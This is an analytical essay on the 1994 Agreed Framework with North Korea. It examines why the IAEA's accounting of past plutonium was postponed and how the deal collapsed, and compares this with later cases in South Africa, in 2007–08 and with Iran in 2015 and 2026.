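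Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board could find North Korea in violation without proof of diversion if it concluded that the agency could not verify that there had been none. Read strictly, this would have allowed the Board to hold an unexplained 2 kilograms against North Korea indefinitely, but May and colleagues expected governments to press the agency to accept more ambiguity. They also warned that if North Korea delayed inspections while improving relations with the South, KEDO's members might disagree about how to respond.

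They advised the IAEA to develop agreed standards beforehand that would at least set limits on the ambiguity. This was sensible, although North Korea could also learn from a published tolerance how much it could hide. The limits would have been safer if they had depended on North Korea's conduct as well as the size of the gap, so that a 2-kilogram gap would be treated as more serious after a refused interview than after inspectors had seen everything they asked for.

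May and colleagues used South Africa as their benchmark. It had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, then accepted special inspections that resolved the discrepancies in its declaration. They thought the IAEA could reconstruct the past at the Yongbyon sites it inspected as accurately as it had in South Africa, if North Korea cooperated to the same degree. They expected North Korea's intentions to become clear quickly once the work resumed.

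### What a finding would have done to the deal

If North Korea had admitted to having undeclared plutonium, the IAEA would have known more about the material and where it was kept. The admission would also have put the Agreed Framework at risk, because the parties had not written down what would follow. May and colleagues called the outcome of this step "crucial and indeterminate".

If North Korea had amended its declaration and Washington had accepted the correction, the reactor project could have continued. But May and colleagues feared that North Korea might then agree to ship out only the fuel from the named facilities. The rest would stay in the country under IAEA monitoring, and North Korea could take it back by leaving the agreement. May and colleagues also thought the deal could end if North Korea stuck to its original figure. GAO likewise warned that the Framework might collapse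 if the IAEA could not verify the declaration with sufficient assurance.

North Korea also had reasons to fear the result, whatever it was. Ronald Lehman, in his introduction to May and colleagues' study, suggested that it might fear exposing a secret weapons programme, or revealing that the programme had achieved little and so losing bargaining power. A finding of only 90 grams would have cleared it of suspicion, but Washington would also have learned that there had probably never been a bomb.

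If the accounting had ended the agreement, KEDO would not yet have delivered the key components. But North Korea would still have had the 8,000 rods in the pond, because the spent fuel was to be shipped out only after the accounting.

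## The reactor timetable and the end of the freeze

North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until KEDO had built much of the first light-water reactor. The timing of the IAEA's investigation therefore depended on loans, labour and suppliers for the building site at Kumho, none of which the agency controlled. Soon after signing the Framework, American officials expected the accounting to start in about 1999 and the first reactor to be ready in 2003. By the time KEDO poured its first concrete in August 2002, both were far behind schedule.

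| Step | Expected in the mid-1990s | Position in August 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply agreement | April 1995 | Signed in December 1995 |
| Delivery schedule | 1997 | KEDO had handed one over in April 2002 |
| Start of the accounting | About 1999 | Not begun |
| First reactor complete | 2003 | 2008 at the earliest |

### Why the reactors were late

None of KEDO's three founders had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so they had to negotiate matters that are already settled for other building projects. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, writes that the parties agreed that KEDO identity cards would serve as passports and that goods could come from South Korea by designated routes, but not across the demilitarised zone. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), KEDO's main contractor, had to build its own roads, housing and power supply at Kumho and level a 60-metre mountain to reach bedrock.

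KEPCO broke ground in August 1997 under a preliminary contract. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, the main contract, worth $4.18 billion, took effect only on 3 February 2000, after the South Korean government had approved it and KEDO had arranged loans from South Korean and Japanese state banks.

KEDO's members also quarrelled among themselves. Japanese officials held up work until KEDO changed "East Sea", the Korean name for the Sea of Japan, to "Sea" in an environmental report. When an American industry body wanted the project to follow US standards for concrete anchors, Japan hesitated to approve more money because it did not want to set a precedent for construction at home.

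North Korea caused some of the delay. Its 1998 missile test strained relations and set back construction, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022) notes. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 labourers in a pay dispute. KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) records that KEPCO replaced them with about 430 workers from Uzbekistan and had to build extra housing for them. This cost more than the pay rises North Korea wanted, according to Aoki, but some KEDO members thought it important not to give in.

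A problem with the turbine generators also threatened to delay the accounting directly, by holding up the IAEA's access to suspected nuclear waste. The "significant portion" that KEDO had to complete first included delivering the generators, but the company that had supplied them for the South Korean plant on which KEDO modelled its reactors declined to take part. At the end of 2001 KEPCO had a replacement supplier but still no permission to buy materials. May and colleagues had warned that April that inspections of undeclared facilities could not begin for at least two to three years, and would start even later if the turbine problem persisted.

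The Japan Times' *Shaky finances threaten to sink KEDO* (2000) put the total delay at seven years and attributed it to political, financial and administrative problems, whereas a completion date of 2008 implied a delay of five. Even 2008 was optimistic, because North Korea's grid could not have carried the output of a single reactor and no KEDO member wanted to pay the billion dollars or more needed to upgrade it. Nobody had settled who would pay for damage after an accident, and the United States and North Korea still needed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

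### Counting back from mid-2005

KEDO's April 2002 delivery schedule put the arrival of the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. The IAEA had to finish its accounting before those components could ship, and the work was estimated to take three to four years. It therefore had to begin by mid-2001 if it took four years, or by mid-2002 if it took three. When North Korea received the schedule, the first date had already passed and the second was about two months away.

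KEDO officials made this point to North Korea when they handed over the documents. They had planned the meeting for March, but North Korea postponed it after President George W. Bush called the country part of an "axis of evil". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *KEDO to be delayed*, the documents specified that heavy equipment would arrive after 2005 unless verification began that year, which would also endanger the 2008 completion date.

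For verification to start on time, North Korea would have had to open its records and waste sites before KEDO had built any part of the reactors. In mid-2001 there was some workers' housing, but KEPCO was still levelling the mountainous site, and North Korea's nuclear regulator did not issue the construction permit until 1 September.

Waiting would also have been expensive. Administration officials expected KEDO to complete the "significant portion" in 2005. If the accounting had begun only then, it would have ended in 2008 or 2009. KEDO's schedule allowed about three years between the first key components and a finished reactor, so the first reactor would have followed in 2011 or 2012. KEDO would have owed North Korea another 500,000 tons of fuel oil for each extra year, or 1.5 to 2 million tons in all.

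The components might have been ready long before that. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reported that South Korean manufacturers expected to have all their heavy nuclear components ready by the end of 2003. The manufacturers would then have had to store the components until the IAEA finished its work.

Negotiators could have avoided much of this by tying the start of the accounting to an earlier stage of construction. KEDO poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002, almost three years before the components were due, an interval close to the IAEA's shorter estimate. The pour was public, and neither side could have disputed it. A calendar date would have been simpler, but it would have required North Korea to start the accounting even if KEDO had built nothing.

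### The quarrel over an early start

The IAEA saw the problem before KEDO issued its schedule. In November 2000 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN General Assembly that the work "should begin immediately" (*IAEA chief hopes progress will lead DPR of Korea to cooperate*, 2000). In May 2001 the agency proposed, as first steps, to seal a laboratory at Yongbyon that had produced isotopes and to begin reconstructing the history of the 5 MW(e) reactor.

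North Korea declined in November 2001, mainly because the Agreed Framework was behind schedule. According to the IAEA (2002), it agreed to let inspectors see the isotope laboratory on the condition that this was a visit, not an inspection. ElBaradei called this "a small but welcome step". UN News (2002) reported that in September 2002 he was still telling the agency's members that the accounting could take three or four years, because none of the work had started.

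Washington also wanted an early start. According to Kerr (2002), in *KEDO Pours Concrete for North Korean Nuclear Reactor*, it feared that waiting would delay the reactors further and strengthen the Framework's opponents in the United States. May and colleagues thought an early start would benefit South Korea, which was paying most of the bill, by letting it learn whether North Korea was cooperating before it had spent too much.

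North Korea maintained that it owed nothing yet and that the other side was late. In August 2002 a Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea had ruled out inspections for at least three years. A week after the concrete ceremony, North Korea's foreign ministry complained that the United States had only just started on the foundations of reactors it had promised by 2003. The ministry said the Framework stood "at the crossroads of abrogation or preservation".

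North Korea had the better reading of the text, and American officials acknowledged that KEDO had not reached the milestone. But North Korea's refusal to start the accounting guaranteed further delays to the reactors, because without the accounting KEDO could not deliver the parts it needed to finish them. North Korea then cited the delays as its reason for not starting. Neither side could break this cycle without giving something up before the Framework required it.

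The dispute soon affected American funding. US law required the president to certify each year that North Korea was complying with the Framework before Congress could pay for the fuel oil. In March 2002 Bush refused to certify compliance for the first time, but he waived the requirement on national security grounds, and the money continued. According to Wagner's *Bush Challenges North Korean Adherence to Nuclear Freeze*, the State Department said it was not accusing North Korea of a violation. The department cited a lack of information about the freeze and North Korea's resistance to comprehensive inspections.

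The refusal put little pressure on North Korea, because the country lost no oil and already doubted that the Bush administration would keep the bargain. The White House had now criticised North Korea for withholding inspections that, by Washington's own account, were not yet due.

### The enrichment allegation

In early October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and told North Korean officials that the United States had evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. On 16 October Washington announced that North Korea had acknowledged the programme.

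The evidence came from intelligence on what North Korea was buying. In a statement that 38 North reproduces in declassified form, the CIA said the programme had begun about two years earlier. In 2001 North Korea began seeking large quantities of materials for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The CIA also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

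Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact. North Korea had tried to buy two electrical frequency converters in 1999 and three more in 2003, but a production plant would need hundreds. In 2003 European and Egyptian authorities stopped the first 22 tons of a 200-ton order of aluminium tubes. The physicist Richard Garwin had estimated that 1,300 good centrifuges would have to run continuously for three years to make enough uranium for one simple bomb. Harrison thought North Korea might have scaled back to a pilot project or to low-enriched uranium, which fuels power reactors but cannot be used in bombs, or might have had no coherent programme.

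Later events partly supported each side. According to 38 North, the analysts who had expected the enrichment plant to take a full decade to start operating were right. The programme was therefore real, but the CIA's earliest date was several years too soon. In October 2002 the plutonium in the cooling pond was a much more immediate danger than enrichment.

Accounts of what North Korea admitted also conflict. Kelly said Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework, acknowledged the programme. North Korea's foreign minister later said Kang had told Kelly only that his country was "entitled" to such a programme, or to something more powerful, and would neither confirm nor deny having one. Kelly could not ask many questions. 38 North quotes Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, who recalled that he had to read his points verbatim and avoid side conversations. She thought Washington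 might have missed a chance to bring enrichment into negotiations because of these instructions.

Some officials did not want such an opening. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter the Framework. Kelly pointed out that analysts still disagreed about when North Korea would have enough uranium for a warhead, but Bolton considered this irrelevant because North Korea was already in violation.

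Bolton was probably right that there was a violation, though it was less direct than breaking the freeze. The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, and Harrison wrote that North Korea had observed those terms scrupulously. But the Framework also reaffirmed the joint declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment facilities, so even Harrison accepted that any enrichment effort was technically a breach.

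He added that the Framework gave the IAEA no right to search for undeclared facilities until KEDO had completed the "significant portion", and that North Korea may have felt no duty to declare an enrichment plant before then. The IAEA, however, held that the safeguards agreement had always required such a declaration. In practice, the postponement meant that inspectors were not looking for undeclared sites. If the accounting had been under way in 2002, they would have had a regular procedure for asking about such sites, although centrifuges are easier to hide than reactors.

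The United States had once resolved a similar suspicion, that North Korea was hiding an underground reactor at Kumchang-ni, by inspecting the tunnel. The inspection, which May and colleagues mention, found no reactor. In 2002 Washington stopped the oil shipments without first arranging a comparable visit.

### The collapse, November 2002 to April 2003

On 14 November 2002 KEDO's board decided to suspend oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze to restart plants it needed for electricity, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. This justification was weak, since North Korea's one finished reactor was small and reportedly not connected to the grid.

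ElBaradei replied the same day. He asked North Korea to leave the equipment in place and proposed a meeting on how to move from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards. North Korea answered on 14 December that the freeze rested on its agreement with the United States and did not concern the IAEA. It had held this position since 1994 and now used it to argue that the seals had no purpose once the Framework had failed.

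The IAEA report to its Board gives the sequence at Yongbyon:

- On 21 December inspectors reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the 5 MW(e) reactor and disabled the cameras. The agency's later fact sheet dates the first cuts to 22 December.
- On 22 December North Korean staff cut all the seals at the spent fuel pond.
- On 23 December they cut the seals at the fuel fabrication plant.
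- On 23 and 24 December they removed the seals at the reprocessing plant, where inspectors had been guarding a small amount of plutonium oxide powder.

During these days the IAEA sent North Korea a list of the equipment that had to stay in place under the safeguards agreement, and North Korea ignored it. On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors out. The last two were due to leave on 31 December. According to the IAEA, the inspectors brought home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras, after about a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched the monitoring equipment being dismantled.

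On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that its March 1993 notice still counted and had only one day left to run when it suspended its withdrawal that June. The IAEA Board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, and on 9 April the Council expressed its "concern".

North Korea restarted the reactor and later said it had reprocessed the stored fuel. Harrison wrote in early 2005 that there was clear evidence North Korea had reprocessed some or all of the 8,000 rods, which had held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium. According to 38 North, the resumed reprocessing supplied the plutonium for the country's first handful of nuclear weapons.

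May and colleagues had pointed out in 2001 that if North Korea expelled the inspectors, it would control any nuclear material still at Yongbyon, which was a reason to remove the fuel from the country. Under the Framework, however, the fuel was to leave only after the accounting, so every delay at Kumho also kept the plutonium at Yongbyon longer.

The collapse also made future accounting harder, because inspectors could no longer measure the plutonium in any rods that North Korea had dissolved, and new waste might have mixed with the old.

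KEDO continued building slowly for most of 2003, suspended the project on 1 December and ended it on 31 May 2006. It had installed eight rings of the steel liner for the first reactor's containment building. The project was still years away from the construction milestone that would have made the accounting due.

### What the monitoring achieved at the end

The monitoring gave governments prompt warning that North Korea had broken the freeze. Because inspectors lived near the plants, the IAEA learned of the breach at each plant within days, and governments did not have to infer it from satellite photographs. North Korea's letter had also given nine days' notice before anyone cut a seal. North Korea could not reprocess all the stored fuel at once, since emptying the canisters alone would take weeks. The Congressional Research Service (2003) thought that North Korea could openly produce weapons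 within six months.

Other governments therefore had some weeks or months in which to act, but they did not stop the reprocessing. Seals and cameras could not prevent it, and two inspectors could not have kept North Korean staff out of their own buildings. According to the IAEA, when ElBaradei knew that his inspectors were leaving, he said "we are completely out" and that he had "no clue" what would happen in the following weeks and months. After they left, monitoring could give no further warning, and outsiders had to judge North Korea's progress from intelligence and the country's own statements.

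The freeze monitoring did not cover enrichment. The United States learned of North Korea's enrichment programme by tracking its purchases abroad, while inspectors at Yongbyon were correctly reporting that the frozen plants were idle. On 6 January 2003 a reporter asked ElBaradei about the agency's failure to obtain a full account of North Korea's nuclear activities. He replied that the agency had verified the freeze of all declared activities for eight years, but conceded that it had never had "a complete picture" (CNN, 2003).

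## Whether the freeze was worth the postponement

The freeze kept North Korea's plutonium plants idle for eight years, but in that time nobody established how much plutonium they had made earlier. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much plutonium North Korea would have produced without the freeze, compared with the 10 kilograms or so it might already have hidden. It also depends on whether North Korea would have accepted an earlier accounting. If not, the United States gave up very little by postponing one.

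### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Wolfsthal put North Korea's potential plutonium output at 6 kilograms a year from the 5 MW(e) reactor, 56 from the 50 MW(e) reactor and 220 from the 200 MW(e) reactor. At about 5 kilograms per weapon, as his figures imply, the three reactors could have supplied more than 50 weapons a year. Only the smallest reactor had ever run by 1994, so eight years' output would have been far below the total of over 2,200 kilograms that the combined rate gives.

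A cautious estimate counts only the small reactor and assumes it would have run no better than before. According to North Korea, nearly all the fuel discharged in 1994 had been in the core since 1986. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculated that this fuel held about 27.6 kilograms of plutonium, or about 3.5 kilograms a year. At that rate, another eight years would have added 28 kilograms. If North Korea secretly replaced the core in 1989, the reactor made the same amount of plutonium in five years, and the estimate rises to 44 kilograms.

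A generous estimate uses the completion dates that a former US defense secretary gave Congress: 1995 for the 50 MW(e) reactor and 1996 for the 200 MW(e) reactor. If each had started at the beginning of the following year and produced plutonium at Wolfsthal's rates until the end of 2002, North Korea would have made about 1,760 kilograms. A middle case assumes that the 50 MW(e) reactor would have started in 2000 and the 200 MW(e) reactor would still have been unfinished in 2002.

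| Assumptions | 5 MW(e) reactor | 50 MW(e) reactor | 200 MW(e) reactor | Plutonium made by the end of 2002 | What the existing plant could have separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 28 kg | 0 | 0 | 28 kg | 28 kg |
| Middle | 48 kg | 168 kg | 0 | 216 kg | 216 kg |
| Generous | 48 kg | 392 kg | 1,320 kg | 1,760 kg | About 440 kg |

The last column reflects the limits of the reprocessing plant. Wolfsthal put its capacity at 220 to 250 tonnes of fuel a year, enough for the two Yongbyon reactors but not for the one at Taechon as well. Most of the plutonium in the generous case would therefore have stayed in spent fuel until North Korea built another plant. But that limit is on tonnes of fuel, and fuel that stays in a reactor longer contains more plutonium per tonne. Wolfsthal's figures imply about a quarter of a kilogram per tonne, whereas the fuel discharged in 1994 contained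 more than half a kilogram. If North Korea had irradiated all its fuel that long, the same plant could have separated 120 to 140 kilograms a year, about twice as much as the table assumes.

The completion dates are the weakest part of the generous case. If North Korea had made only the graphite blocks it admitted to, the 200 MW(e) reactor could hardly have been ready in 1996, and Wolfsthal was right that both reactors were years from completion. But GAO reported that the IAEA could not rule out additional components. If North Korea was hiding finished blocks, the reactors were closer to completion than it admitted, and the freeze prevented more plutonium than the middle case suggests. In that case, the inspectors also knew less about what was being frozen.

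North Korea never resumed work on either reactor after 2002. This could mean that it would not have finished them in the 1990s either, or that eight idle years had left the structures beyond repair. In the second case, the freeze kept preventing production after it ended. The available evidence does not show which explanation is right. The middle case is a reasonable guess, but only the cautious figure is safe to rely on.

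For eight years, the freeze also kept North Korea from separating the 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium already in the spent fuel, enough for five or six bombs. North Korea reprocessed the fuel after expelling the inspectors, so the freeze delayed the separation but did not prevent it.

#### Setting it against the unexplained plutonium

Even the cautious 28 kilograms is nearly three times the 10 kilograms at the top of Wolfsthal's range for past production. Any plutonium from past production would have existed whatever the two governments signed, so by postponing the accounting the United States gave up only the chance of finding it sooner.

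A simple calculation shows how good that chance had to be. Suppose the freeze prevented F kilograms. Suppose also that Washington could have held out for a freeze and an immediate accounting together, with probability *p* of getting both and otherwise getting neither. Holding out would have been the better choice only if

*p* × (F + 10) > F, or *p* > F / (F + 10)

Washington would have needed to be at least 74 per cent sure that North Korea would give in if F were 28 kilograms, and at least 96 per cent sure if F were 216 kilograms.

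The formula treats every kilogram as equal, but a country's first bomb matters more than its tenth. If the 10 old kilograms count three times as much as new ones, the threshold in the cautious case falls to 48 per cent. The formula also assumes that sanctions would have achieved nothing if North Korea refused, and it leaves out the risk of war, which counts against holding out. Even at 48 per cent, the case for holding out was poor. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to just two waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, so an even chance that it would accept a full accounting a year later seems optimistic.

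### The case against the bargain

Critics objected first to the example the agreement set. North Korea had very probably filed a false declaration, had kept inspectors out and had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then received a promise of two reactors and several more years to account for its nuclear material, and other governments under suspicion might have expected similar treatment.

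American officials replied that the freeze went further than the NPT. This was true but did not answer the objection, because the treaty does not let a member choose when inspectors may check its declaration. A better answer is that few governments could have copied North Korea, which had a recently discharged reactor core, a plant to reprocess it and an army that could make any war very destructive. Iran, whose past nuclear work was also under suspicion, got no such delay in 2015.

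The critics were also right that evidence was disappearing, since the short-lived isotopes in the spent fuel had almost all decayed by 2002. But the parties could have postponed the accounting and still recorded those isotopes if the Framework had required evidence to be preserved. According to GAO, the IAEA was still looking in 1998 for ways to reconstruct the reactor's history by combining measurements of rods removed before 1994 with other evidence. The larger loss came after the freeze, when North Korea restarted the reactor and reprocessed the fuel.

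The charge that Washington gave up its leverage is stronger. In June 1994 the United States was seeking sanctions, and it dropped that effort in return for a freeze that North Korea could reverse at any time. Washington gained new leverage from the reactors it could withhold, but by 2002 this was much weaker than North Korea's. North Korea could start separating five or six bombs' worth of plutonium within weeks, while the United States could only threaten to withhold a reactor that was due in 2008 at the earliest and that North Korea already doubted it would ever get.

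This imbalance came mainly from leaving the fuel at Yongbyon until after the accounting. The negotiators could have separated the two steps and postponed only the accounting. North Korea might have refused to give up the fuel rods early, though, since they were its best insurance against American default.

The last major criticism is that the freeze did not block uranium enrichment. North Korea did pursue enrichment, and inspectors at Yongbyon could not have detected it. An accounting in the mid-1990s would probably have missed the programme too, since the CIA thought it had begun only in about 2000. But a completed accounting would have given the IAEA experience with undeclared sites and a right to visit them that worked in practice.

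Enrichment also replaced only a small part of what North Korea had given up. The CIA estimated that the enrichment plant could supply material for two or more weapons a year, while Wolfsthal estimated that the 50 MW(e) reactor alone could have supplied enough for 11. Critics therefore have a stronger case when they argue that North Korea was breaking its word while receiving American oil than when they argue that enrichment made the freeze pointless.

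38 North proposes a standard for judging such breaches. An agreement is verifiable if no "militarily significant" breach is likely to go undetected for long, and smaller breaches are not sufficient reason to cancel it. The Framework meets that standard on enrichment, because American intelligence spotted the purchases years before the plant could work. The postponement does less well, because one or two bombs are militarily significant for a country that otherwise has none, and after eight years nobody outside North Korea knew whether it had them.

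### The case for the bargain

Defenders of the freeze argue first that the United States had no better option. In the summer of 1994 it could have pressed for sanctions, bombed the plants or waited. China might have vetoed sanctions, which also risked a war. Bombing might have destroyed the reactor and the reprocessing plant, but the United States did not know where to find any plutonium that North Korea had already separated, and the bombing would have destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium there was. Waiting would have let North Korea reprocess the spent fuel.

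This argument is convincing against critics who wanted a full accounting at once, but much weaker against those who would have accepted a postponement on better terms. Washington might have asked for a fixed start date, sealed records or instruments on the waste tanks, none of which would have required North Korea to reveal its past nuclear activity in 1994. The public record does not show how hard American negotiators pressed for such terms. North Korea later resisted the seals and instruments when the IAEA asked for them, but by then it had signed a text that did not require them and had little to gain by agreeing.

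The second argument is that the United States and its partners gave little before they saw results, and the outcome largely supports this. North Korea received at most 4 million tons of fuel oil, assuming KEDO delivered the full yearly amount for all eight years. It also received help canning its spent fuel, which served American interests at least as much as its own. At Kumho it had little more than a levelled site and the first concrete. This aid would soon have grown, however, because KEDO had begun the main construction work and owed more oil for each year of delay.

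Defenders also point to the withheld nuclear parts, without which the reactors were useless. This protection worked as designed, since KEDO never shipped a key component and North Korea ended up with an unfinished building. Withholding the parts limited KEDO's losses, but it could persuade North Korea to open its records only if its government wanted the reactors, expected to get them and thought it could survive the accounting. By 2002, at the very least, the government no longer expected to get them.

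On balance, the defenders have the better case that the freeze was worth postponing the accounting. The freeze stopped at least 28 kilograms of new plutonium, and probably much more, and no available alternative was likely to uncover the old plutonium. The critics are more persuasive about the drafting, because negotiators could have settled the preservation of evidence, the date of the accounting and the removal of the fuel differently without giving up the freeze.

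### The 2007–2008 accord

Negotiators postponed verification again in 2007. By then North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and was negotiating with the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and Russia in the Six-Party Talks. In an agreement of 3 October, described by 38 North, it agreed to disable its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, making them slower and more expensive to restart, and to provide a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes. The others promised energy aid. The United States also agreed to ease trade sanctions and remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

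The agreement did not provide for checking the declaration, and the parties left that to a later phase. North Korea delivered the declaration on 26 June 2008 and reportedly listed 38 kilograms of separated plutonium, at the low end of American estimates. The fuel discharged in 1994 had held 25 to 30 kilograms, so only about 8 to 13 kilograms remained for everything else, including any plutonium made after the reactor restarted in 2003. That left little room for plutonium from a hidden 1989 core. The main dispute was again over how much plutonium North Korea had separated before the end of 1991, along with its help in building a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

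Washington decided it wanted verification arrangements before going further. Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, openly acknowledged the change, describing it as a decision to "move up issues that were to be taken up in phase three" into phase two.

In July North Korea went some way to meet the demand by accepting visits to its declared sites, a review of documents and interviews with technical staff. The new governments in South Korea and Japan wanted a written protocol, and President Bush agreed. American officials drafted a very intrusive one, and in late July the White House put off removing North Korea from the terrorism list until it accepted the draft. North Korea stopped the disabling work on 14 August, began restoring the plants soon afterwards and barred IAEA inspectors from Yongbyon on 9 October.

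The American negotiator Christopher Hill had visited Pyongyang at the start of that month with a revised draft. His counterpart, Kim Kye Gwan, did not accept the draft itself but agreed to much of its content:

- access to operating records and even personal notebooks
- interviews with technical staff
- measurements of nuclear materials, and samples of waste and of the environment, at the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel plant
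- access to undeclared sites by mutual consent

This was more than the IAEA had obtained in seventeen rounds of talks under the Agreed Framework. On 11 October Bush took North Korea off the terrorism list, over Japanese and South Korean objections. The State Department said a joint document codified the new measures. In December, however, North Korea denied that the written agreement mentioned sampling and called the demand for it "little short of seeking a house search". South Korea and Japan insisted on halting energy aid, and the United States agreed. Talks on 8 to 11 December failed, and North Korea accelerated its weapons programmes.

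38 North blames the collapse on the United States, saying that it reneged first and prompted North Korea to do the same. The sequence of events supports this, since North Korea stopped the disabling work only after Washington had added a condition. But if North Korea's figure of 38 kilograms was false, that would also explain why it objected to sampling while agreeing to visits and interviews. Sampling had exposed the discrepancies in its 1992 declaration, and it had refused sampling ever since.

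Whichever explanation is right, the accord had the same weakness as the Agreed Framework. The parties had created a declaration that some of them did not believe, without agreeing how or when to test it. Under the Framework, Washington mostly accepted that the accounting was not yet due, and the accounting never began. In 2008 Washington tried to change the order of the steps after North Korea had started to carry out its part, and the disabling stopped as well. North Korea's concessions that October suggest the other governments might have got a written commitment to at least some verification in 2007 in exchange for the same benefits.

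### South Africa after 1991

South Africa took these steps in the opposite order from North Korea. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs from highly enriched uranium and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect that September, and the IAEA immediately began checking its declaration of nuclear material. Inspectors examined the enrichment plant's operating records and compared its calculated output with the uranium stock that South Africa presented.

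The government still kept the weapons themselves secret until President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in March 1993. The IAEA then sent weapons specialists to examine the abandoned programme. South Africa invited inspectors to visit any site they asked for, including undeclared ones. By September 1993 the agency had reported finding no sign that the declaration was incomplete. The work had taken two years, at the lower end of the range May and colleagues gave for North Korea.

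South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted the world to believe it. An accurate accounting therefore helped its government, and inspectors who found a discrepancy could expect an explanation. In North Korea, an accurate accounting would probably have shown that the declaration was false, and the government meant to keep its programme as insurance. The South African case suggests that an immediate accounting works when a state has already given up what the inspectors are looking for, but it is a much weaker guide to persuading a state that hasn't.

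### Iran's fixed schedule in 2015

Iran was a harder case, since it denied ever having had a weapons programme. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. On the same day it signed a separate "roadmap" with the IAEA on its suspected weapons research. Iran had to provide written explanations by 15 August and complete the agreed steps by 15 October, and the agency's Director General had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

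Both sides kept to the schedule. The Director General's assessment, issued on 2 December, concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work before the end of 2003. Some activities had continued afterwards, but the agency found no credible indications of any after 2009. The Board of Governors closed the matter on 15 December, and the main sanctions relief began a month later. Iran had to take part in the process to obtain this relief, but the relief did not depend on a favourable finding, an assurance that the Agreed Framework did not give North Korea.

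The investigation was thin because its schedule was short. Iran had altered a building at the Parchin military site where the IAEA suspected explosives tests, and the agency said the changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The IAEA closed the file with several answers incomplete. Within four years inspectors found traces of uranium at a place Iran had never declared, which led to another long dispute. As a result, the Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

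The roadmap dealt with past research rather than kilograms of missing material, so five months would have been too short for Yongbyon. North Korea and the IAEA could still have set deadlines for individual steps, such as handing over the log books and sampling the waste. Deadlines would not have guaranteed full answers, but the IAEA could have reported a missed one immediately, without waiting for construction at Kumho to progress.

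The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) recounts that most of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only until President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, despite Iran's compliance. Iran then expanded its enrichment far beyond the agreed limits.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and IAEA inspectors lost access to the sites and the most dangerous material there. The agency later estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the attack began. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in January 2026 that inspectors had visited all 13 declared sites that escaped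 the bombing but none of the three main targets (Reuters, *Standoff with Iran over nuclear inspections cannot last forever, says IAEA chief*). Before inspectors could visit those, Iran had to report what had happened to the sites and the material.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and in June Washington and Tehran concluded a 14-point memorandum to stop the war. *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text* (Treene, Liptak and Salem, 2026) reproduces it in full. Under paragraph 8, the two governments would decide what to do with Iran's enriched uranium through a mechanism they had yet to negotiate. At a minimum, Iran would down-blend the uranium on site under IAEA supervision, mixing it with less enriched uranium until it was no longer close to weapons grade.

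None of the 14 points required Iran to declare how much enriched uranium it still had or where it was, or to admit inspectors before a final deal. The down-blending might have implied an accounting, since inspectors could measure whatever Iran brought to them, but they would have had no way to tell whether Iran had presented everything. American officials told CNN that Iran had made further nuclear commitments, not included in the text, through back channels.

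Paragraph 9 resembled the 1994 freeze. Until a final deal, Iran would maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. But a freeze needs a baseline, and nobody outside Iran could say what the status quo was in 2026, when inspectors could not enter the bombed sites. In 1994, inspectors visited every frozen plant within six weeks of the signing and already had the spent fuel under seals and cameras.

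The timing of American benefits also differed. Under the memorandum, negotiations on the remaining issues, including the uranium, could begin only after several other steps had started. Most of these were American, such as easing the naval blockade, allowing Iranian oil exports and releasing frozen funds. In 1994 Washington had put off its largest benefit, the nuclear parts of the reactors, until after the accounting. Under the memorandum it would grant substantial benefits before the two sides had discussed an accounting, though most sanctions would remain until the final deal.

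The Arms Control Association called the memorandum "flawed but welcome" because the text did not block Iran's routes to a bomb but could, it thought, lead to negotiations that would. Those negotiations never began. *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms* (Sim, 2026) reported that by 23 June the US and Iran publicly disagreed about inspections. Trump said that Iran had agreed to them "long into the future", while Tehran said it had made no decision on IAEA access.

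Disputes over the Strait of Hormuz led to new military strikes at the end of June, and on 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over", according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026). The 60-day term ran out in mid-August, and MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that neither side had announced an extension.

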